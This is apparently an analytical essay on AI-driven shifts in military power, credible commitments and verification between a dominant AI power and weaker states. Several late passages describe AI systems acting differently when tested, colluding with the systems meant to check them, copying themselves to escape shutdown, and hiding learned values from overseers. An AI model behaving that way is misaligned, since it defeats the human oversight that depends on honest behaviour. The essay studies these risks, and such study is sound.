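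### Acting before the leverage disappears

A weaker state that expects to lose the leverage its weapons provide has a reason to use that leverage now. It may act before it knows whether the weapons will still work in ten years.

Suppose a settlement today would be worth 50 to the weaker state and a war today would be worth 20. On those numbers alone, it should settle. But suppose it also expects that in three years the stronger state will be able to disarm it, break the settlement and impose terms worth 10. If the weaker state cares mainly about what happens after those three years, it is choosing between 20 and something close to 10, and war looks better. This is a commitment problem like the one over a disputed territory, but here AI creates it by changing the balance of strength so quickly.

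*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that countries that see themselves falling behind will probably attack the leader's AI programme. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues more cautiously that they might accept a risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. Pruet and his colleagues think the likelihood of an attack depends on how suddenly the advantage arrives. If AI improves a country's position gradually, its rival has time to wait and adapt, but if a small lead could become decisive overnight, waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

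Winter-Levy compares how fast the leader advances with how fast its rivals respond. Rivals would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and have years to prepare, but they might not notice better software for reading the satellite pictures that the leader already collects. A secret advance avoids provoking an attack while it stays secret, but it also gives the weaker side no time to protect its weapons. Pimpale sees a similar choice for the leader, since an open build-up might persuade a rival to give in without a war, whereas a secret one helps the leader only if it launches a nuclear attack.

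Fear of losing a deterrent to AI could cause trouble even if the technology never worked. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent would have the same reason to act as one that was right.

The history of the rogue states suggests that a deliberate attack on the leading AI power is not the most likely response, at least from a small country. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all feared that the United States would overthrow their governments, but none attacked it first to prevent this. They hid their programmes, sought weapons or bargained. An attack would probably have led the United States to do what they feared. China or Russia could risk more, and either could start with something short of war, such as sabotaging the leading power's chip supplies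 or corrupting its training data.

A frightened government is more likely to make its weapons quicker to fire. Goldstein and Salib mention giving launch authority to more people, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Horowitz expects the countries least sure of their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks with automation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgement. If such changes added a 1 per cent chance each year of an accidental launch, the added risk over a decade would be almost 10 per cent.

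The leader could gain from a treaty limiting its satellites and interceptors, although Pimpale thinks it has no incentive to sign one because only the weaker side would benefit. Until its shield was finished, the leader's own cities would be exposed to an accidental launch or a desperate attack. Limits could reduce that danger if they persuaded other countries to keep their weapons under slower, safer control, but those countries would first have to believe that the leader was keeping to the limits.

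## Could a dominant AI power make promises that weaker actors believe?

A country that agrees to limit or give up its weapons is betting that the stronger side will behave well later, when little forces it to. Cebul and his co-authors argue that greater strength makes threats easier to believe and promises of restraint harder to believe. A lead in AI could widen the gap in power far beyond anything seen in 1991–2015. In those years, the United States still had reasons to hold back, such as North Korea's artillery and the deaths and expense a war would bring. A dominant AI power might have few such reasons.

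The promise matters most to a weaker actor that would give up its only means of retaliation. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to it if the stronger side keeps its word, but a betrayal would leave it 100 worse off because it could no longer resist. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above about 17 per cent. If it kept enough protection to limit that loss to 40, it could accept a chance of up to 33 per cent. The promise also has to last. A 2 per cent chance of betrayal each year comes to 18 per cent over a decade, which is above the 17 per cent limit, so a government that trusts the stronger side fairly well may still be sensible to refuse.

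### A strategy of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is written for American policymakers. It examines how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their countries' survival, even if it easily could. The aim is to protect the United States, since a rival that expected to be trampled might attack first.

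Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to believing such promises. A government's behavior while others can still hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Its intentions may also change, because voters elect someone else or because the prospect of so much power changes the people in office.

This rules out spending unrecoverable money, a familiar way of showing good faith. An aggressive government would spend it more willingly than a restrained one, because it has more to gain from avoiding an attack until its lead is complete. After that, the money would be gone whether or not the government kept its promise, so having spent it would be no reason to hold back. A penalty has to apply only if the government breaks its promise, and it has to exceed what the government would gain by doing so, so a penalty of 100 would not deter a government that values domination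 at 1,000.

A record of restraint, the remedy that Cebul and his colleagues favour, has the same problem. It works because a government that breaks its word loses a reputation it values. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and other states can punish the United States only while they still have some leverage over it. The United States also has a poor record, having bombed Libya in 2011 and withdrawn from the Iran agreement in 2018. Reputation should matter more while the dominant power's lead is still growing, because if it betrayed one weak state, the others would be warned in time to act.

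The measures Patell and Guest think Washington could start soon are modest. It could keep talking to its rivals and appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. It could get developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which describe how they want their AI to behave. Congress could also take back some control over decisions to go to war. Presidents of both parties have argued that they could bomb Libya, Syria and Iran without its approval. The wording of a new law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a disarming strike by AI-controlled weapons might not meet either condition.

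Other governments could read a new law or a published specification, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a secret weapons programme obeyed it. The Pentagon can report on its most sensitive programmes to only a handful of members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending this practice for weapons developed with AI. That would keep Congress better informed, but a rival would still have to trust Congress.

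Some think several weak measures together might be enough to reassure a rival, because the rival will already be unsure about so much. It may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States would be that country, or that it would abuse its position. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, it puts the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. A signal that halved its estimate of the chance of abuse would reduce that to about 6 per cent. This is a good argument about China or Russia, but it is weaker for a government that Washington has called a rogue and tried to overthrow, because that government will expect much more American hostility from the start.

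### Deals that need less trust

A staged exchange, such as the Agreed Framework of 1994, divides a bargain into small steps so that neither side risks much by taking the next one. But after the last step, the stronger side has no more concessions to wait for. If the weaker side expects to be betrayed then, it will stop one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, as in the chain-store paradox, so the whole deal can fail. The steps also differ in how much they put at risk. A country with 60 warheads could give up 10 and still deter an attack almost as well as before, but giving up the last few would remove its protection.

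An AI lead would add a problem for staged deals that the negotiators of 1994 did not face. If the stronger side's advantage doubled between steps of a deal, the weaker side's remaining weapons would be worth less in trade at each step. The weaker side would therefore want to settle quickly, but a staged deal takes time.

Another remedy is to let the weaker side keep some protection, as in 2015, when Iran kept the means to resume enrichment. This has the great advantage of not depending on anyone's good intentions. But whatever protects the weaker side can usually also do harm, and a dominant power that feared an engineered disease would be very unlikely to let a weaker actor keep some of it. It might accept a less dangerous deterrent, such as conventional missiles that could hit a few valuable targets. That would help only if the dominant power's AI could not disable the missiles.

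Outside guarantors have a discouraging history. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent arms, but they did not fight, and the 1994 agreement had not obliged them to. A guarantee against a dominant power would be harder to enforce, because nobody else would be strong enough to force that power to comply. A guarantor would instead need to hold something the dominant power did not want to lose.

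### Computing power as a hostage

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make its promises more believable by housing a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Money would work less well, because the host would have to return it eventually, and an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, since the United States could keep using them.

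It is hard to set the number of chips, because a stock that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The United States might also retake the chips by force, though it would have to attack the host and the weaker state at the same time. And the weaker state would have to believe that the host would destroy the chips, which would mean angering the strongest country in the world for another country's sake. The host would have little reason to do that if the weaker state had already fallen.

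An automatic penalty would take that decision away from the host. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. They compare it to the Iran agreement's snapback rule for restoring sanctions. But diplomats took weeks over snapback and could see who had triggered it. A rival able to forge evidence of an American strike could switch off American defences just before its own attack.

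They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s. To trust such a system, rivals would have to be sure that the limits were real, that nobody could fool the sensors, and that the United States did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields. A simpler limit would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace only has to detect its location, which is much easier than recognising aggression.

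Patell and Guest call all three mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to them today. I would expect the chips to come first, because companies already build data centres abroad for commercial reasons.

### Inspecting the AI itself

If outsiders could examine the dominant power's AI, they might not need hostages. They would have to establish that the systems they knew about could not or would not help to trample anyone, and that no hidden systems existed. Ruling out hidden systems could mean tracking most of the large computing sites in the United States. Washington would resist, partly because inspectors might learn how to build better AI. Iraq also worried in the 1990s about what inspectors might learn, but in this case the stronger side would have secrets to protect.

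Removing only the dangerous abilities may not be enough either. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in physics or biology that engineers later turned into weapons. Some researchers hope to build limits into the chips, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could take several years to develop.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building the limits into the system's behaviour. Their AI agents would carry out a government's orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would write out its reasoning as it identified the parts of the treaty that might apply, weighed the plausible readings, and estimated how likely the action was to breach it. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse.

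This could ease a fear that Maas and Olasunkanmi attribute to countries behind in AI, which is that a leader will withdraw its promises as the gap grows. A government that relied on such agents for much of its military and intelligence work would find a treaty hard to break, because the agents would refuse to help. It would also be less able to blame a violation that benefited it on an AI acting without orders.

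The agents would need to be good lawyers. AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law contest in 2025 earned average to superior marks, though judges found the legal analysis weak. AI has improved a great deal since, so this may be less of a problem than knowing whether an agent will refuse. In one set of tests, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Models have behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also questions the assumption that an agent can reflect on the law and decide to refuse.

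Even an honest and competent agent would not hold its owner to a promise for long. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can retrain it cheaply to stop refusing requests. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the agents in use were still the ones they had approved. Because AI now helps build its successors, an agent would also have to refuse to work on a new system that lacked the same limits.

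### Programs that can read each other

Clifton raises the more radical possibility that AI systems able to inspect one another could make commitments that no human government can. The idea comes from open-source game theory, which studies games played by computer programs that can read each other's code. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to keep or break a deal. Payoffs are listed with A's first.

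| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the deal** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the deal whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both break it and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

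Suppose each player submits a program to make the decision, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that keeps the deal if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise breaks it. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If A secretly switches to one that always breaks the deal, B's program detects the difference and breaks it too, which leaves A with 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, a situation called a program equilibrium. Governments can't do the same, because nobody can read a president's intentions and the president can change them after the other side has acted.

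Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a sturdier one. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Other researchers proved that two copies of this program cooperate if the search can run long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that can see only part of each other, and found that cooperation increased with how much they could see. They treat this partly as a warning, because AI systems assigned to check each other might collude instead.

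Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time. When models wrote programs to play each other, models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

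Newer models would probably score higher, but these were short programs. An advanced AI is a neural network with a vast number of weights, and nobody can read its intentions from those weights in the same way. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers on the subject often assumed AI would have an elegant design that similar systems could easily understand.

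The inspected code also has to be the code that acts. Clifton imagines two robots that play the game by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but a robot may still press the wrong button unless something connects its program to its arm. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could let its counterpart examine copies of it, or that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. A dishonest owner could still supply a false copy or keep another system in reserve. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check after the event, which is much easier for inspectors. Checking afterward suits a dispute over a shipping route, but it would do little to help a government that discovered the deception after it had disarmed.

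A more basic difficulty is that a dominant power may have no reason to make its promises credible. In the table, A wants a deal because B can leave it with only 1. If A could take 5 by force whatever B did, it would gain nothing from letting B read its program. Clifton lists as unsolved the question of when agents would want to be open in this way. A dominant power would have the most reason to bind itself early, when the weaker side could still deny it something it wants.

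### Racing to commit

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. If North Korea threatened to launch nuclear weapons unless it received food, the threat would normally sound like a bluff. It would become credible if the government could hand control of the launch to an AI that was certain to carry out the threat, and could prove this to Washington. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI's ability to make commitments could enable extortion and make it impossible to back down in a crisis.

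The target could respond by committing never to pay. Whoever commits first has the advantage, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this advantage could push AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. If two systems each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of something before learning what the other has done, neither can back down. This can happen even if neither is greedy. In his example, two AIs resolve to punish bullying, but they disagree about what counts as a fair demand and end up at war.

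Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was large. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, and an AI might also see the danger and wait. But he argued that each side gains individually by committing early, even though both would be better off waiting, and that rewriting code is much easier than making a lifelong vow.

Openness might help or make things worse. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished. But a commitment not to back down is useful only if the other side can see it, and openness makes it easier to see. Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side threatens to fight only if the other refuses a specified division of what is in dispute. This works if both have chosen the same division. He also acknowledges that research on credible commitment could make threats more effective.

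### Changing governments and changing machines

Elections have made American promises harder to believe. Patell and Guest illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the weaker side would lose 20 from a war now and 100 from being trampled later. It does better to fight now if it thinks the chance of an aggressive successor is above 20 per cent, even if it fully trusts the present government. If every election has a 10 per cent chance of producing such a successor, the chance over three elections is 27 per cent, which is above the threshold.

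An AI whose aims never changed would remove that risk. A weaker state could examine it once and, if the inspection was sound, rely on it for decades. But if its designers had made a dangerous mistake, nobody could correct it. Developers want to be able to change a system's goals for this reason, but that ability would also let them cancel the system's promises. Patell and Guest add that a method for making good principles permanent would also work for bad ones.

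A change in an AI's aims might be harder to detect than a change in a government's. Elections have dates, and candidates say in public what they plan to do, while an AI's aims might shift during retraining, or when it built a successor, without anyone outside noticing. Inspectors could, however, run a copy of the AI in a simulation where it had overwhelming power and watch what it did, which they can't do with a president. The copy might still realise it was in a simulation and behave well for that reason.

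The promise might not have to last for decades. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. A 2 per cent annual risk of betrayal adds up to just under 10 per cent over five years, which the weaker state in the first example could accept. China might reasonably hope to catch up in that time, but North Korea would need a much longer promise.

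## Which conditions of 1991–2015 might be missing?

The American record with rogue states covers one superpower, four governments and 24 years, and it provides less evidence than it appears to. A dominant AI power would face different weapons and opponents, and it might not be a government. Some of these differences would make its position easier than that of the United States, and others would make it harder.

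### How much can four cases show?

The four cases influenced each other. A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to three of the governments. Before Gaddafi disarmed, he watched the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein, and North Korea and Iran then watched what happened to Gaddafi. If the United States had not invaded Iraq, the other three cases might have gone differently.

The list also leaves out governments that gave way early. Miller found that the countries with the most to lose from sanctions mostly never started a weapons programme. Others gave up weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around the end of the Cold War, and by the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Of the four rogue states, only Libya negotiated its own disarmament. Adding South Africa and the three former Soviet republics raises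 the success rate from one in four to five in eight. That gives American policy too much credit, because South Africa acted largely for its own reasons and the three republics could not readily have used the warheads. But the rate depends on which countries are on the list, and the cases of the four rogue states are most useful to a dominant power that has already met a refusal.

Lessons also depend on when people draw them. In 2005 Libya looked like a model of peaceful disarmament, but by 2012 it looked like a warning against disarming. The Iran agreement seemed to be working in 2017. The Iran case is still unresolved, so its lesson may change again.

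### How leaders use comparisons

In 1965 American officials deciding whether to fight in Vietnam thought about three earlier events: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that Britain and France signed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Vietnamese defeat of the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Korea suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, while Dien Bien Phu suggested that they would fail as the French had. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified papers to argue that officials relied on these comparisons to make decisions, and not only to defend them afterwards. He also found that policymakers often use comparisons badly.

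*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) lists six things that, according to Khong, a comparison does for a leader. The comparison defines the situation, shows what is at stake and suggests a policy. It also helps the leader judge whether the policy would work, whether it would be right and what could go wrong. A bad comparison can therefore mislead a leader on all six.

The historian Ernest May complained that policymakers looking for a historical analogy "seize upon the first that comes to mind". Mumford describes how references to Munich made doubters look weak before the invasion of Iraq, though few people who mentioned it cared much about what had happened there. People could misuse the history of the rogue states in the same way. Someone who wants to be tough on a weaker AI power can point to North Korea's cheating, and someone who wants a deal can point to Gaddafi's death.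 Neither example is useful without an account of what caused it.

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt advised officials to list the similarities and differences between the present and the past. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, May wanted further discussion whenever a list had fewer than three of each. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) suggests also asking what new evidence would make the comparison implausible.

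*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics say the technologies are too different, since AI is mostly software, private companies build it, and it changes very fast. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative, because it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail with AI. This is a good reason to do the research, but politicians may adopt the policy before anyone has checked whether it would work. Hatz also repeats warnings from this literature that nuclear history happened only once and that nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

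### Finding a weapon

North Korea and Iran needed large plants to make material for a bomb. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) cites American estimates from 1993 that such plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a simple plant for making biological agents would cost about $10 million. In 1999 a Pentagon agency spent $1.6 million to build a small facility that could have made such agents. The OTA, a former research office of the US Congress, warned that producing a militarily useful quantity might take only days, and that nearly all the equipment needed also has ordinary uses.

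AI adds another kind of dangerous object, a model that someone has copied.

| Activity | What it needs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear material | Uranium, and reactors or centrifuges | Usually large plants, though a centrifuge hall is easier to hide |
| Making a biological agent | A microbe and common equipment | Little that differs from vaccine work |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | Data centres and their power supply |
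| Running a copied AI model | A file and far fewer chips | Almost nothing |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that an agreement needs more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or weapons. Data centres are easy to find, but their chips could be used for chatbots, laboratory research or military work.

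Biology has been the hardest field to monitor. Paxton and Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that the treaty banning biological weapons has no monitoring system and that it has been extremely difficult to work out who has developed such weapons. But Smithson (2025) points out that United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme, which Iraq had gone to great lengths to hide among civilian facilities. That took about four years in a country that had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and few governments would give inspectors so much access.

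A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place and can copy the file again, whereas stolen uranium leaves a gap in someone's stock and can go into only one bomb. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden model after someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning".

AI will also help the people searching. It can compare satellite pictures, shipping records and purchases on a scale that no intelligence agency could manage by hand. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests AI inspectors that would examine a site and report only whether it complied. Such an inspector might have helped in Iraq, where Saddam feared that people searching his palaces would learn how to kill him.

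Daley is more doubtful. Methods that detect violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and governments have to worry about what a future AI could learn from data they hand over today. Better monitoring could therefore make governments less willing to accept it. AI could also help people hide a laboratory, as it might help them hide missile launchers.

Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms if only a few of many suspects were guilty. Suppose one laboratory among 1,000 is making a weapon, and a detector has a 99 per cent chance of flagging it and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each innocent laboratory. The detector will flag about eleven laboratories, ten of them innocent, so each flagged laboratory has only a 9 per cent chance of being guilty. If there were ten suspects instead of 1,000, as there might be with nuclear plants, a flagged site would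 have a 92 per cent chance of being guilty.

This is especially dangerous if AI also makes attacks easier, because then, as with Iraq, weaker evidence may seem enough. An attacker that requires at least a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is guilty would spare all eleven, but one that requires only 2 per cent would have a reason to hit them all. Inspecting the laboratories first would be much better, if their governments agreed and there was time.

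The change in detection probably hurts the dominant power, at least for biological weapons and copied AI models. It would hurt innocent weaker actors more. Good surveillance could help both sides, since a government that can show it has no weapon is less likely to be bombed by mistake.

### Opponents without a capital city

Kim Jong Il, Saddam, Gaddafi and Iran's leaders each had a country to lose, and the United States knew where to retaliate. A small group may have no territory, and it might carry out an attack without being identified. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a 2025 paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, stresses that deterrence works only on attackers who think they might get caught. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can help trace the source of nuclear material. A cyber attack or a disease with a long incubation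 period could be much harder to trace.

Such groups existed in the 1990s too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI would give a similar group the expertise that Aum lacked. Generous and colleagues judged in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, but thought this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

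The number of opponents matters as well. If each of four governments has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With 1,000 groups that each have a 0.1 per cent chance, that rises to about 63 per cent. A dominant power could bargain with four governments one at a time, but hardly with 1,000 groups, some of which it would not know existed.

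For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part non-proliferation plan to limit what rogue actors can do instead of trying to change what they want.

They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and cameras in data centres would show that the chips were still there. A chip could also measure how long signals take to reach it from known places, estimate which country it was in, and shut down if someone had smuggled it.

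They would also protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. They would not try to keep out the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter the models' inputs and outputs and check who their customers are, so a virologist at a known institute could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

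Controls on chips would work best against someone who has to train a powerful model from scratch. They would do much less about a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and, as Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge, nobody can take a public model back. Generous and colleagues doubt that governments can deny people access to the knowledge in AI models, because safeguards break easily, freely available models are not far behind the best, and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

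If downloadable models keep catching up within months, American controls alone would provide only months of delay. That could still be valuable if defenders used the time well. In 2004 Koblentz estimated that developing a new vaccine took eight to ten years, and turning a disease into a weapon two or three. In 2020 the first Covid vaccines took less than a year. If AI speeds up vaccine development more than weapons development, a short delay might be enough.

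The dominant power should at least get more help against terrorists than the United States got against North Korea. After 1991 Washington paid to secure Soviet weapons and nuclear material in Russia, because neither government wanted terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to want dangerous AI kept from terrorists too. That shared interest is plausible when the terrorists are a death cult, but less so when they are an armed group that one of the great powers finds useful.

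An AI system outside human control could be harder still to deter. It might steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, to buy computing power. Generous and colleagues think sanctions and even force may lose their effect once such a system can copy itself and secure its own electricity and chips. Destroying one copy out of a thousand would do it little harm. Until then, people could still switch off the machines it ran on, but they would have to find it first, and Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

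### Sanctions and protectors

For most of 1991–2015, no great power was willing to shield a rogue state from sanctions completely. The Security Council unanimously adopted all its main sanctions resolutions against North Korea from 2006 to 2017. But in May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a new one, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions.

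Iran also found a way round American pressure. By 2024 China was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports, largely through small refineries. The sanctions of 2012 had worked by threatening to cut foreign banks off from the dollar, but these refineries had little business in the United States to lose. The sanctions still hurt Iran, which had to sell at a discount and struggled to bring the money home, but Chinese purchases gave it an income with which to hold out.

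Russia and China did this even though the United States was still stronger than either of them. A dominant AI power could face the same problem, because a protector only has to supply what the dominant power is withholding, not win a war against it.

In AI, the dominant power's leverage would come mainly from chips and access to the best models. American companies have an enormous advantage in chips, so this leverage is already powerful. It could grow if hospitals, banks and armies around the world came to depend on the dominant power's AI, which it could switch off in a day. The oil embargo on Iran, by contrast, took months to put in place and needed the help of many other governments. If Miller is right that dependence stops countries from starting weapons programmes, the dominant power might have far fewer rogue states to deal with.

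But governments would see the danger of depending on the dominant power for AI. Each time it cut someone off, others would have more reason to build their own systems or to rely on free Chinese models, even if these were somewhat worse. A terrorist group that had already downloaded a model would lose little by being cut off.

A dominant AI power could also offer better rewards. Gaddafi wanted American parts for his oil industry, and North Korea wanted reactors, which it never received. A country whose AI produced new medicines or cheap energy could share them at little cost. On balance, economic pressure would probably work better than it did for the United States if no rival could supply similar AI, and worse if one could.

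### What held the United States back

The danger to Seoul restrained the United States in 1994. Throughout 1991–2015, its weaker opponents could do far more damage to US allies and troops abroad than to American cities.

AI might weaken this restraint by improving defences and replacing soldiers with machines. Generous and colleagues suggest that countries may go to war more readily if fewer of their own people would die. Chamberlain argues that opponents resisted partly because they expected Americans to tire of a war. They would have less reason to expect an army of machines to tire.

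The dominant power might also become more vulnerable at home. In 2003 Saddam could do almost no harm to the United States itself, but a weak state with a capable AI might be able to cut off electricity in American cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the software running power grids and waterworks can go years or decades without security updates, and that transformers can take years to replace. However, the dominant power's own AI could also find and repair many of the weaknesses.

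American courts did little to prevent wars. Members of Congress sued over Kuwait in 1990, Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011, but no judge stopped any of these wars. Courts interfered more with sanctions. In 2013 Britain's Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut Iran's Bank Mellat out of the British financial sector.

Voters and legislatures mattered more. In August 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, President Obama prepared to bomb Syria. Britain's parliament refused to take part, and Obama then sought approval from Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes. The threat of bombing helped, but so did the delay, which gave diplomacy time to work. Disarmament was incomplete, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

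A dominant AI power without such limits could act faster and make more believable threats, which would help it coerce other countries. But it would find it harder to reassure them, and so to persuade them to disarm voluntarily, because a parliament that can stop a war gives other countries some protection. If the dominant power were a coalition of democracies, as Amodei hopes, some of these limits would survive because each member could refuse to take part.

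### Less time to bargain

Libya's disarmament took nine months to negotiate. Iran and the other powers took 20 months to get from their interim deal to the final one. The balance of power changed little during either negotiation.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, AI would advance as much during twenty months of talks as it otherwise would in almost 17 years. The two sides might finish with an agreement about systems that no longer mattered.

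Developing ways to verify agreements has also been slow. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. They never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An international group of experts later spent two decades working out how to detect such tests, and their work became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley says verification for AI cannot take that long, and recommends short trials of monitoring methods before governments begin formal talks.

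The two sides might not know when the balance had changed. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials still would not believe the test had happened. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, there will probably be no such clear sign when a country builds an AI far beyond human ability. A weaker government could then refuse a deal it would have accepted if it had known how far behind it was.

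The change may be slower. The same essay notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and even a brilliant AI needs factories to produce weapons. Armies may therefore take years to change even if new models arrive within months. But software attacks need no factories, so the balance could still change quickly in that field.

Speed would help a dominant power act before others could arm, but it would make a settlement harder to reach, because a record of keeping promises takes years to build. It would also leave less time to discover mistakes. American leaders had nearly four months of fresh inspections before they invaded Iraq and were still wrong about its weapons. Some governments may respond to having less time by removing people from the decision to launch. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately"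 if an attack endangered its command system.

### If the dominant power is itself an AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI until they could no longer manage without it. Someone might deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated research might move faster than the safeguards. In the first case, there might be no ultimatum and no obvious moment when an AI became the dominant power. Weaker governments might go on negotiating with a president whose armed forces depended on systems the president did not really control.

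Competition makes this more likely. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to domination, which could prevent any dominant AI power from arising. But if rivals can't tell how close a project is, they may act too late or sabotage a harmless one.

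The United States wanted security, oil at a reasonable price and friendly governments, and it had no plans to settle Americans in Libya. Its opponents could partly understand these aims, but an AI's aims might be much stranger. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that models develop values that nobody programmed. They also say that rewarding good behaviour may only teach a model to hide those values, and they compare it to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board.

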